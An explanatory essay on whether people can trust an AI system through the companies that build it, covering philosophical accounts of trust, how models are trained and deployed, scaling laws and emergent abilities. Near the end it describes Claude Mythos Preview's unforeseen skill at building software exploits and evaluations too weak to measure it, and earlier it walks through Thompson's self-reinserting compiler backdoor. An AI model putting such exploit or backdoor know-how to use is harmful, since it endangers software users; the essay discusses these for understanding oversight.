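# Trusting an AI through its makers when they cannot predict or control it

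## Trust, reliance and why people look past the machine to its makers

People who hand a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system often say they do so because they trust the company behind it. Suppose a self-employed architect uses an AI agent that reads her email, sends replies, moves appointments and files the rest without asking her about each step. She has never looked into how it works. When a friend asks why she lets it write to her clients, she says she trusts the company that makes it, a well-known firm with a reputation to lose.

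Her answer fits a view common among philosophers who write about technology. They hold that an AI system, like a lift or a bridge, is the wrong kind of thing to trust, so a person who seems to trust one is really trusting the people who built and maintain it. Philosophers applied this view to bridges and cars before they applied it to chatbots. It is harder to defend for AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems cannot always predict, explain or control what those systems do. Whether the view holds for AI depends on what it claims, and so on what trust is.

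The philosopher Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust is a three-part relation: one person trusts another with something valued. The architect has put several things she values at risk, including her clients' confidences, her reputation and, if the agent can accept a builder's quotation, her money. Baier added that trusting someone usually gives them some discretion, which they can abuse by doing too much. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well. The architect's agent has similar discretion when it decides which messages are urgent and which can wait. The architect's answer leaves open whom she is trusting with all this.

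### Trust and reliance

Almost every philosopher of trust separates it from reliance. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform. People rely on chairs, timetables and the weather, but they don't think a chair has wronged them if it collapses. Trust adds something to reliance, and the main theories differ over what that is.

Baier holds that trust is reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. Baier also described shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, and they may also trust him to want his customers unharmed.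 People often hold both attitudes at once. By this standard, the architect's stated reason supports reliance but not trust, because a firm can protect its reputation without caring about her.

For Richard Holton, to trust someone is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail you. Alberto Giubilini, writing about ChatGPT on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, retells Holton's example of a climber who can pull herself up by a rope or by a companion's hand. She may think them equally reliable. If the rope gives way, she has no one to feel betrayed by, but she will feel betrayed if her companion offers a hand and then makes no effort to lift.

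Karen Jones argued that only things with wills can have good will, so only they are candidates for trust. *Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011) quotes her remark that an old car that gets her from one place to another "is reliable rather than trustworthy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reproduces a passage in which she counts firms and government bodies as having wills and allows that the agents people trust may be "natural or artificial". Her rule therefore makes the car company a candidate for trust but not the car, and it leaves room for later theories on which people can trust some machines directly.

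Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment and thought that motives were beside the point. In her example, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and someone else relies on eating the leftovers. That person has no complaint on a day without leftovers. But if the two have been planning their lunches together, and the colleague has in effect undertaken to bring the food, the person who goes hungry has reason to expect an apology. To distrust someone, on this account, is to believe that they have a commitment and decline to rely on them to meet it. In an illustration from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a patient has no cause to distrust a doctor for suggesting a treatment other than opioids, because the doctor never undertook to supply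 opioids.

These theories disagree about a good deal, but they all treat trust as reliance plus a normative expectation, one about what the other party ought to do as well as what it will probably do. A breach of that expectation can count as betrayal. Reliance alone involves no such expectation.

The definition fits friends more easily than companies, because it is much harder to say what good will means in a firm with thousands of staff. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley asked whether a trustworthy corporation is more like a trustworthy spouse or a well-made car. She argued that people could explain most of their dealings with organisations without separating trust from reliance, though she did not rule out that organisations might be trustworthy in the full sense. Commitments look more promising than good will as a basis for trusting companies, since companies constantly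 make them in contracts, privacy policies and public promises.

People who know nothing of an organisation's motives can fall back on another attitude. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, describe this attitude, which some philosophers call confidence. A patient who has never met a hospital's staff can still expect decent treatment, because laws, professional norms and certificates govern the hospital's work. The architect's attitude to her software company may include a good deal of this confidence.

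### Ryan's argument that nobody can trust an AI

The philosopher Mark Ryan makes the fullest case that AI itself is not the kind of thing people can trust, in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for trustworthy AI and applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology as well as to the people and organisations around it. Ryan accepted the idea of trusting the people but objected to extending it to the technology.

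1. All the main accounts of trust include confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that it is competent to do it, and vulnerability if it fails. People can stand in all these relations to an AI system.
2. The affective account, which comes from Baier and Jones, also requires good will. The trusted party must care about the person who trusts, and the thought that this person is counting on it must move it to act. An AI system feels nothing, and its own outputs do not matter to it, so it fails this account.
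3. The normative account requires a trusted party that can grasp what it ought to do and that others can properly blame if it does not do it. Nobody can hold an AI system morally responsible, so it fails this account too.
4. The rational account treats trust as a calculated prediction that the other party will perform, whatever its motive. An AI system passes. But a prediction of performance with no interest in motive is what everyone else calls reliance.
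5. People can therefore rely on AI, and they cannot trust it.

The argument relies heavily on its fourth step. Ryan supports this step with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, so on the rational account they trust him. That seems wrong, because they know he would behave differently if the sanctions went away. If he does change, he will have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

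Some philosophers would still call the women's attitude a kind of trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner counts "predictive trust" as a genuine variety, though one that cannot be betrayed. This weakens Ryan's argument less than it may seem to. If Faulkner is right, people can trust an AI system in the way they trust a good alarm clock, but not in the richer sense, where one party owes something to the other.

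The details of the second step are more dated. Ryan restricted the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. He also described a machine's show of emotion as a response that someone had programmed in advance. That describes older software better than the general-purpose models behind today's email agents, which learn their behaviour from data. Anyone who applies the argument to such an agent needs other grounds for claiming that it feels nothing. The third step depends much less on how the machine works. If the architect's agent sends one client's drawings to that client's competitor, it has no money to compensate anybody and no licence to lose, and a reprimand would have no consequences for it.

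### From the machine to its makers

Ryan objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI" largely because it lets the makers avoid responsibility. He thinks that if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making system, the carmaker cannot excuse itself by pointing to the car's independence. Others had argued that when machines learn and act for themselves, no one has enough control over them to be held responsible. Ryan replied that companies keep their duties even when a product behaves differently from its design.

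He used the auction site eBay to show whom people trust once machines are ruled out as objects of trust. Buyers rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related goods, but they trust the company and its people to run fair auctions and deal with fraudsters. If an algorithm's decision harms a buyer, the people who built or used the algorithm without adequate safeguards have broken the buyer's trust. The algorithm itself has not. He drew a similar lesson from other philosophers' example of a passenger who gets poor service on a flight and resents the airline without resenting any particular member of its staff. The passenger's complaint is against the airline because the airline undertook to provide the service.

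Ryan wanted people to speak of "reliable AI" and to keep the word "trust" for organisations and the individuals in them. A slightly different approach is to keep the everyday way of talking and explain it as trust in the people behind the thing. Nickel reports that when someone says she trusts a bridge not to crumble as she crosses, some philosophers think she is really trusting the builders and the officials responsible for its upkeep. Nickel himself thinks this explanation leaves something out. Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, record the same idea about AI, that people may trust a system "in a derived sense" by trusting those who designed, built or tested it.

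Here, proxy trust means trust in an AI system that is really trust in the people or organisation that made and maintain it. It is one of several attitudes that "I trust my email agent" might express. The architect might merely be relying on the agent and using the word loosely, as people do about cars. She might have slipped into treating it as a person who wishes her well, which Ryan would call misplaced trust. Or she might really trust the company, which keeps faith with her, or fails to, through the agent. Only this last case is proxy trust. Her answer to her friend suggests that she means something like this.

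### What the makers make, and who they are

Proxy trust directs attention to the people who "made and maintain" a system, and with AI both verbs cover unfamiliar kinds of work.

The architect's agent is built around a model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, starts with random weights and runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, much of it from books and the web. At each point the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm, rather than an engineer working by hand, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing so draws on a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

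A model in this state is good at continuing documents and poor at following instructions, so the developer trains it further. The developer usually shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which works by reward. The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt receives a score from human raters, a second model trained to imitate such raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the data, tasks and scoring, but has no rulebook that states how the resulting model will handle a furious message from a client, so it finds out by testing.

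After training, a company can give the model further instructions in ordinary language through a system prompt, a block of text placed before whatever the user types and normally hidden from the user. In the architect's case, the company might tell the model that it is an email assistant, should write politely and briefly, and must ask before sending anything with an attachment. Different system prompts can produce very different behaviour from the same weights. Because the model learned to follow instructions through training, a system prompt makes the requested behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it.

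The architect's messages go to a data centre, where a company runs the model and sends back its output, which engineers call serving the model. The company can therefore change what she uses at any time, by swapping in newly trained weights, rewriting the system prompt, or altering how it serves the model, for instance by adding a filter or limiting the computing power used for each reply. Any of these changes can affect how the agent treats her email while her screen looks the same. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights for others to download and cannot then update or recall the copies.

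A model becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools. By itself, a model only produces text. The program treats certain pieces of that text as commands, such as a request to search the inbox or send a message. It carries out each command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model's output marks the task as done. The architect might type only "clear my inbox and move Thursday's meetings", and the agent may then take forty steps that she never specified. Manzini and colleagues single out this feature when they discuss an assistant's agency, using the example of an assistant that organises a birthday party and pays for the venue from the user's bank account. Every email that the architect's agent opens also becomes part of the model's input, so text written by strangers enters alongside her instructions.

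The company she has in mind may not have trained the model. Many firms that sell AI products build them on another organisation's model. Such a firm is a deployer, which writes the system prompt, picks the tools and decides whether the agent must ask before it sends an email. The developer trained the weights and may later replace them. The architect is the user, who sets the goal and gives access to the inbox. Sometimes a single company is both developer and deployer, so "the company behind it" is clear. When the roles are split, she needs to be more specific about which company she trusts, and for what. If the client's drawings went to the wrong person because the email product had no confirmation step, the omission was the deployer's. If the step was there but the model's summary on the confirmation screen named the wrong recipient, the fault may lie in training that the deployer never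 saw.

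## How trust in a maker is supposed to reach the machine

The architect may trust the firm that sells her email agent, and that firm may also have trained the model inside it. But the agent, not anyone at the firm, will read tomorrow's messages and decide what to send her clients. Her trust in the firm gives her a reason to let the agent handle her inbox unsupervised only if the firm's good qualities affect how the agent behaves.

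### The engineers behind the artefact

People have long trusted strangers through the things those strangers built. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, calls this relationship "linear but indirect", because it runs from the user to the technology and from the technology to the engineer. Patients meet their doctors and clients their lawyers, but a driver on a bridge never meets the engineer who calculated the loads. She presumes that whoever designed the bridge took suitable care. Professional codes give that presumption some support, since nearly all of them commit engineers to avoiding harm to the public and to working from up-to-date expertise.

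Trust of this kind is hard to observe while things go well, so Nickel looks at whom people blame after an accident. The first Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended the cantilever design beyond its previous range of use without enough testing. He was also out of touch with the people on site, who had seen growing signs of strain. The public lost confidence in both Cooper and the engineering profession. After a second disaster at the same place, Canadian engineers developed a ceremony in which many new engineers still acknowledge their responsibility to society and receive a ring as a reminder of it.

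More recent failures have led people to distrust organisations as well as, or instead of, engineers. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and a motorway bridge operated by Autostrade collapsed in Genoa. In both cases people came to distrust the company and the government bodies that should have been overseeing it. Nickel's explanation is that responsibility had spread. During the twentieth century, states took on the job of limiting technological risk, and later large companies and auditors took over part of the checking. He suspects that when trust is spread across so many parties, people want someone in particular to trust, and some settle on a product or a famous founder such as Steve Jobs. The architect's remark about a well-known firm fits this history, since she could not name a single engineer who worked on her agent.

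Her remark is also very general. Pitt (2010), in *It's not about technology*, argued that questions about trusting technology are really questions about trusting people, and that even then we have to ask what we are trusting a person to do. Cook (2010), in *The technological trustworthy*, accepted Pitt's conclusion but disagreed with him about what trust is. Pitt's requirement to be specific raises a problem for the architect. She can trust the firm's staff to keep her messages on secure servers, because they run the servers. But she worries mainly that one client's drawings might be sent to another client, and the agent sends those, not the staff.

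### The bridge, the car and the ignition

According to Nickel, the philosopher Gloria Origgi explains trust in a bridge as trust in its builders. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require attributing motives to steel. Nickel applies it to his own car. If it is right, his trust that his Honda will start must be an attitude, perhaps one he has never put into words, towards the Honda Motor Company and its employees.

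Nickel thinks that trusting a car cannot consist entirely of trusting its makers. He argues that a person can trust something to perform in a certain way only if she, or someone she cares about, could realistically rely on it to perform that way. When Nickel turns the key, he relies on the ignition system to fire. Honda's employees do not fire it, and if the engine starts, nobody would normally say that they started his car. He therefore does not rely on them to start it. By his principle, he does not trust them to start it either, so what he trusts to start the car must be the car itself.

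*Trust in engineering* repeats the objection with a comparison from the theatre. A play's author and director stay off stage but take most of the responsibility and criticism for the performance, and someone might say the same of the engineers behind an automated system. Nickel answers that users do not rely on engineers for the particular performances that a task calls for. He adds that the comparison applies equally to buses and bannisters, so it leaves nothing special about trust in automation. This second reply has little force against people who explain trust in machines as trust in makers, because many of them would accept that AI is no different from a bannister in this respect.

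The complaint about reliance is harder to dismiss, but it has an answer. Although nobody at Honda fires the ignition this morning, the driver relies on Honda's staff to have designed and tested it properly, and Nickel's principle allows her to trust them for that. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has developed the fullest version of this answer. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, holds that people who use instruments such as clocks to form beliefs have a right to expect certain things of the designers and manufacturers. If a clock gives someone the wrong time, whether she was justified in believing it depends on whether the fault reflects a failure to meet one of those expectations. Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, sums up Goldberg's position as "design-dependence", the view that technologies are products of other people's work and that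 those people are responsible for them.

Goldberg's answer makes proxy trust coherent, but it divides the driver's attitude into two parts. She trusts Honda's staff to have designed and tested the car well, and she expects a car designed and tested well to start. The expectation is a prediction about how closely a product's behaviour follows from the care that went into it, not trust in anybody, and it could be wrong even if she is right about the staff. Nguyen illustrates this in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* with a climber who has to decide whether to trust an old rope. The manufacturer may have been scrupulous, but the rope's history since it left the factory is what matters now.

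The prediction that a new car will start is so safe that hardly anyone notices making it. Engineers know what an ignition system does, the design stays the same after the sale, and a great many identical cars have started on cold mornings. An email agent differs from the car in two ways. First, Honda's staff have finished their work before the driver turns the key, whereas the company that makes the architect's agent runs it on its own machines and can alter it overnight. She therefore relies on what the company is doing now as well as on what it did last year, so Nickel's objection has less force against her than against the driver. Second, the agent's behavior is harder to predict. Neither company's staff carry out the action themselves, but training determines the agent's forty steps through her inbox much more loosely than an ignition's design determines whether it fires.

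The architect might try to do without the prediction. Nickel discusses a proposal by Maarten Franssen on which a driver's entitlement to a car that starts can be a right to have the manufacturer, or the dealer if the car is second-hand, keep their side of a deal. Nickel thinks people can also feel entitled to an artefact's performance without having a claim on anyone. A right like the driver's does not depend on how the machine behaves. If the agent sends the drawings to the wrong client, the company may owe the architect an apology or some money. But that right gives her no reason to think the agent will send them to the right client, which is what she was looking for.

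### The argument against relying on an AI through its makers

Once the prediction is separate from the trust, the case against proxy trust in advanced AI can be set out in five steps.

1. An AI system cannot be a genuine trustee, so trusting it can only mean trusting its makers.
2. Trust in the makers warrants relying on the system only if their competence and good will reach its conduct.
3. Competence and good will reach its conduct through the makers' foresight of what it will do, their understanding of what it did, the notice they give of changes, and their control over it in use. Answerability stands behind all of these.
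4. For advanced models, these are largely missing.
5. So trust in the makers does not warrant relying on the AI, and it does so even less as the system's autonomy grows.

Premise 1 is Ryan's conclusion, and others have reached similar conclusions. In *Can we make sense of the notion of trustworthy technology?*, Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010) looked at intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems that combine people and machines, the technologies that seem best suited to being trusted. They concluded that a notion of trustworthiness that involves motives does not straightforwardly apply to either. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection to "trustworthy AI" back to the premise that trust requires a human quality that technologies lack.

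Some philosophers disagree. Tallant (2019) argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* that people really do trust inanimate objects, as when they trust a ladder to hold their weight. For Nguyen, one form of trust is to stop asking whether something will do its job, and people can trust ropes, the ground and an online calendar in this way. Both may well be right about how people feel, but the architect learns nothing about her agent by ceasing to ask whether it will behave. Premise 1 does need a small qualification, since it applies only to someone who means trust in the full sense.

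Premise 2 requires the makers' virtues to carry over to the product, which can fail to happen even when people fully understand the product. Nickel imagines a recruiter whose employer uses AI to sift job applications. The developers care about fairness, so they build the tool to ignore each candidate's name, age and sex. The recruiter cares about fairness too, but she thinks it requires affirmative action, which depends on the information the tool ignores. The tool goes against her values even though everyone involved means well and it works as designed.

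Nickel uses the case to hypothesize two conditions for warranted trust in an automated system. The first is that if the user knew the reasons that influenced the system and thought them over, she would find them relevant and strong enough in light of her own interests. The second is that she has some support for expecting the system to do the task adequately, which could come from her own experience of it, the judgement of her peers, or a commitment by the designers and deployers to take her interests into account. On this proposal, trust in the makers can help meet only the second condition, so the architect's good opinion of the firm would not be enough by itself.

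In other cases the makers' character directly shapes the product. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, gave an example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. He had tampered with a compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into a form machines can run. Whenever his compiler translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password of his own. Whenever it translated a fresh copy of itself, it put the tampering back in. He could then delete every trace from the compiler's readable source code. Anyone who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong, but the compiler built from it would still have added his password. Thompson therefore suggested, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

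Thompson's advice makes sense because he knew exactly what his program would do. A user who knew he was honest would have known the program was safe. Reading a trained model, like reading his compiler, does not tell a user whether it is safe. But the developer cannot work out its behaviour from the weights either, so an honest developer can release a model that does things the developer did not intend.

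Premise 3 lists what the makers need for their care to affect what a system does. Nothing in Nickel's account of the Quebec Bridge suggests that Cooper wished the workers harm. He lacked foresight, because he had taken the design past the point where engineers knew from experience how it would behave. He also lacked control, because the people on site could see signs of strain that he did not know about, and he could not act on those signs, whatever concern he felt for the workers.

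Understanding matters most after something has gone wrong. If the architect's agent misdirects a drawing and the developer cannot work out why, the developer can try a change but cannot be confident that it has removed the cause. Users also need notice of changes because they adapt to how the agent behaves. After six months the architect knows what her agent handles well and what she should check, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Goldberg thinks users of an instrument have a right to expect to be told of any innovation relevant to how they use it. He also allows that users may have duties, such as winding a watch or checking that a clock has not stopped. The company maintains the architect's agent for her, so she depends more on being told about changes.

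Answerability gives the makers a reason to use whatever foresight and control they have. Nickel counts two kinds of evidence as sound grounds for trusting a technology. The first is that failure will bring an effective sanction, such as a punishment, a damaged reputation or lost business. The second is that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their own reputations on the technology. Both show that the designer has a strong interest in serving the user. Dixon would go further and hold technologies themselves accountable for their effects on what people know, though not responsible, since they have no intentions. In practice this means evaluating their outputs against accepted standards, which is worth doing, but people still have to do the evaluating and act on the results. Sanctions make people try harder, but a developer that tries harder may still be unable to predict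 what its model will do.

### Premise 4 and the narrowness of the conclusion

Premise 4 is an empirical claim that could hold for some companies and models but not others. Philosophers have mostly argued for part of it. Nguyen raises that part against Goldberg, arguing that many of the artefacts people trust, including machine-learning algorithms and the networks that form on social media, have grown beyond their creators' ability to understand or control them.

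Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, develops the point about understanding for scientific instruments. Scientists constantly use equipment whose workings they do not understand. According to Koskinen, most philosophers who write about trust in science consider this harmless because somebody understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it, and the scientist trusts that person. She argues that many AI applications have no such person, because their computation is too fast and complex for any human to follow. Nobody understands them fully enough to take full responsibility for them. Scientists can still rely on such an application, but she calls this reliance blind.

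In a reply, *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that relying on an opaque system does not require trust. Its counterexample is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can compare AlphaFold2's predictions with shapes measured in laboratories, whatever they think of the company that made it. The reply does not affect most of the five-step argument, because that argument's conclusion concerns only what trust in the makers can warrant. Someone who accepts every premise can still rely on an AI system because she has tested it, or because its mistakes are easy to correct.

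### How much the developer's character matters

The developer's virtues can reach the system to a greater or lesser degree, although the word "reach" in premise 2 can suggest that it's all or nothing. A small calculation, using only invented figures, helps show what follows from this.

Let G stand for good conduct by the system, say that the architect's agent gets through a week of email without a serious mistake. Let D stand for the developer's being competent and well-meaning. P(G) is then how confident she should be in the agent, and P(D) how confident she is in the developer. The developer's character matters to the agent's conduct by the amount

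T = P(G given D) − P(G given not D).

If a good developer's agents behave much better than a bad developer's, T is large. If both behave alike, T is zero. Her overall confidence in the agent averages over the two possibilities about the developer:

P(G) = P(G given D) × P(D) + P(G given not D) × (1 − P(D)).

The same sum rearranges to P(G given not D) + T × P(D), so each extra percentage point of confidence in the developer adds T percentage points of confidence in the agent.

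| Invented case | P(G given D) | P(G given not D) | T | P(G) if P(D) = 0.80 | P(G) if P(D) = 0.95 | P(G) if P(D) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good developers' agents seldom fail | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.912 | 0.9705 | 0.99 |
| Good developers' agents often fail | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The developer makes no difference | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When good developers' agents seldom fail, learning more about the company is well worth the architect's time. Suppose she reads its safety record and her confidence in the company rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Her confidence in the agent then rises from 0.912 to 0.9705, so she expects about three bad weeks in a hundred instead of about nine.

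When good developers' agents often fail, the same research raises her confidence in the agent only from 0.76 to 0.79. Even if she were certain that the developer was competent and kind, her confidence would rise only to 0.80, and she would still face one bad week in five. The only change from before is that the good developer's agents fail more often, as one would expect of a developer that means well but cannot foresee or control what its model does.

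T does not measure how well a system behaves. In the case where the developer makes no difference, the architect could rely on the agent with more confidence than in either of the other cases at a P(D) of 0.80, but none of that confidence would come from trusting anyone. Thompson's compiler is at the other extreme. If G is the absence of a secret password, T is close to 1, because an honest author makes G nearly certain and a dishonest one could make it nearly impossible.

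The arithmetic also complicates the last clause of the argument, that trust in the makers warrants less as autonomy grows. Suppose that a good developer's agent takes each step correctly with a probability of 0.999 and a bad developer's with 0.99, and that mistakes at different steps are independent. Over a single step the developer's character hardly matters, since T is only 0.009. Over forty unsupervised steps, the chance of a mistake-free run is about 0.96 for the good developer's agent and 0.67 for the bad developer's, so T is about 0.29. Over four hundred steps the chances are about 0.67 and 0.02, and T is about 0.65. On these figures, the developer's character matters more as runs get longer, and autonomy weakens proxy trust only in the sense that being certain the developer is good gives less assurance that the run will go well. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because real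 mistakes are not independent: an agent may catch its own slip or build on it.

### Incoherent, unwarranted, or warranted but insufficient

Sceptics of proxy trust in AI can have quite different objections, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

The most radical objection to such trust is that it is incoherent, meaning that it makes no sense to trust a company for what its AI does, however good the company is. Nickel's ignition argument is the best case for this objection, and Goldberg's answer limits how much the argument can prove. The architect would be wrong to trust the firm's staff to send Thursday's email, because they don't send it. But she can trust them to have trained and tested the agent carefully, to warn her before they change it, and to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. If proxy trust were incoherent, better prediction and control would not improve it, so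 a critic who thinks they would help is making a different objection.

Second, the trust may make sense but be unwarranted, because the architect lacks good grounds for it or because it gives her no grounds for relying on the agent. She may have set P(D) too high because she knows nothing about the company beyond its advertising. Or she may know the company well while T is close to zero, so that she can infer almost nothing about the agent from what she knows. Better information about the company would correct the inflated P(D), but it would not help if T were near zero.

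Trust can also be warranted but insufficient. The architect may have excellent grounds for thinking well of the developer, and the developer's character may make a real difference to the agent, but her resulting confidence may still be too low for the task. A P(G) of 0.79 might be enough for an agent that drafts replies for her to read before she sends them, but it would be far too low for one that accepts builders' quotations on her behalf. She can sometimes make up the shortfall from other sources, such as a confirmation step or her own experience of the agent.

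The conclusion of the five-step argument, that trust in the makers "does not warrant relying on the AI", could mean that proxy trust is insufficient for demanding tasks or that it is unwarranted for every task. The premises give more support to the first reading. Premise 4 is that foresight, understanding, notice and control are largely missing, which leaves room for some of each. If some remains, T will usually be smaller than it is for a car but still above zero, and the argument shows that proxy trust is insufficient for demanding tasks. To show that it is unwarranted for every task, a critic would have to establish something much stronger, such as that the models of careful developers behave no better than those of careless ones. A defender who wants to rely on an agent for demanding work solely because they trust its maker has to show both that the developer is honest and skilled and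 that honest and skilled developers produce agents that seldom fail.

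## When developers do not foresee what a model can do

A developer that means well can make an agent that seldom fails only if it has some idea, before release, of what the agent will do. Foresight here means a developer's ability to say before release what a model will be able and inclined to do. Developers have a great deal of foresight about some things and almost none about others. They might try to foresee:

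- how large the model's average error will be at the end of training
- which capabilities it will have, such as reading a floor plan or negotiating in Portuguese
- which behavioural tendencies it will have, meaning what it usually does when it could do several things, such as asking before it sends an attachment or just sending it
- what it will do on a single occasion, such as when an angry message from a client arrives next Tuesday

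Developers can forecast the average error very well, but it tells the architect almost nothing about her inbox.

### Why the average error is easier to forecast than the rest

Engineers measure the error of each prediction that a model makes in training by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that really came next. A confident wrong guess therefore costs a lot and a confident right one costs almost nothing. The average over billions of predictions falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds computing power. Researchers call such curves scaling laws, and a common way to write one is

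loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing power spent on training, E is a floor that extra computing power cannot lower, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent. A developer can train several small models, find the constants that fit them, and estimate the average error of a much larger model before paying for it.

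The averaging that makes the curve smooth also hides individual skills. Suppose that one prediction in a million depends on a certain skill, and that a larger model acquires it, raising the probability it gives to the right continuation in those places from 0.01 to 0.9. The average loss falls by about 0.0000045, too little to notice. A developer could forecast the loss to three decimal places and still not know whether the model would have the skill.

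In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) described models whose loss is predictable but whose specific capabilities, inputs and outputs are not. They argued that predictable loss encourages companies to build such models quickly, even though the models' unpredictability in other respects makes it hard to anticipate what will happen after release.

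A model's tendencies depend heavily on the rewards that the developer uses late in training, and no equally reliable curve connects those rewards to what the model will do in situations that the training did not cover. Some of the resulting surprises are trivial, like the frequent mentions of goblins that OpenAI investigated in its models. Single acts are also hard to predict. The program that runs a model usually picks among likely continuations partly at random, so the same message can get different replies, and the developer does not know in advance which messages the model will receive.

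### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Capabilities looked especially hard to forecast after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while models above a certain size did much better. If abilities appear this way, testing small models gives no warning of what a large one will be able to do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. For example, suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers and gives a mark only when all ten digits are right. If a new model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is p^10.

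| Model | Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The middle column rises steadily. The last column barely changes across three models, then rises sharply. On a test of a hundred sums, the first two models would most likely score zero or one. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that better statistics would remove some of the apparent jumps, since a short test cannot distinguish very low accuracy from zero.

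Scoring does not seem to explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also tested this, scoring two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also disputes that the jumps disappear in the charts Schaeffer and colleagues offered as evidence.

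Developers face a practical difficulty whichever side is right about the curves. Users often care whether the whole task succeeds, and the architect's agent has failed if it sends nine drawings to the right clients and the tenth to a competitor. Small errors in a forecast also grow when many things must go right together. If a developer expects each digit of a ten-digit answer to be right 90 per cent of the time and the true figure is 95, it will expect 35 per cent of answers to be fully correct when the real share is 60. Somebody also has to choose a task before anyone can plot its curve, so these methods give no warning of an ability that nobody thought to measure.

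Work from 2026 finds that developers can forecast a model's abilities under good conditions, but not reliably outside them. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy on particular tasks often follows a simple curve when researchers control how they train the models. But models trained with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely after the later stages of training, which often bring out latent abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a new forecasting method but still describes reliable prediction for particular tasks as a challenge.

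### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks, so Anthropic offered it only to partners who would use it for defence. Writing for Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) said that the company had not explicitly trained the model to do this and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost never built an attack unaided. In one experiment it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

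In this discussion, an emergent capability is one that appears in a model although nobody specifically trained for it or predicted it. Anthropic's statement covers the training, but it is less clear whether anyone had predicted the ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. It had already thought of the danger of attacking skill and had tests for it, but Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of nearly all of them, so they could no longer show how skilled it was. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities.

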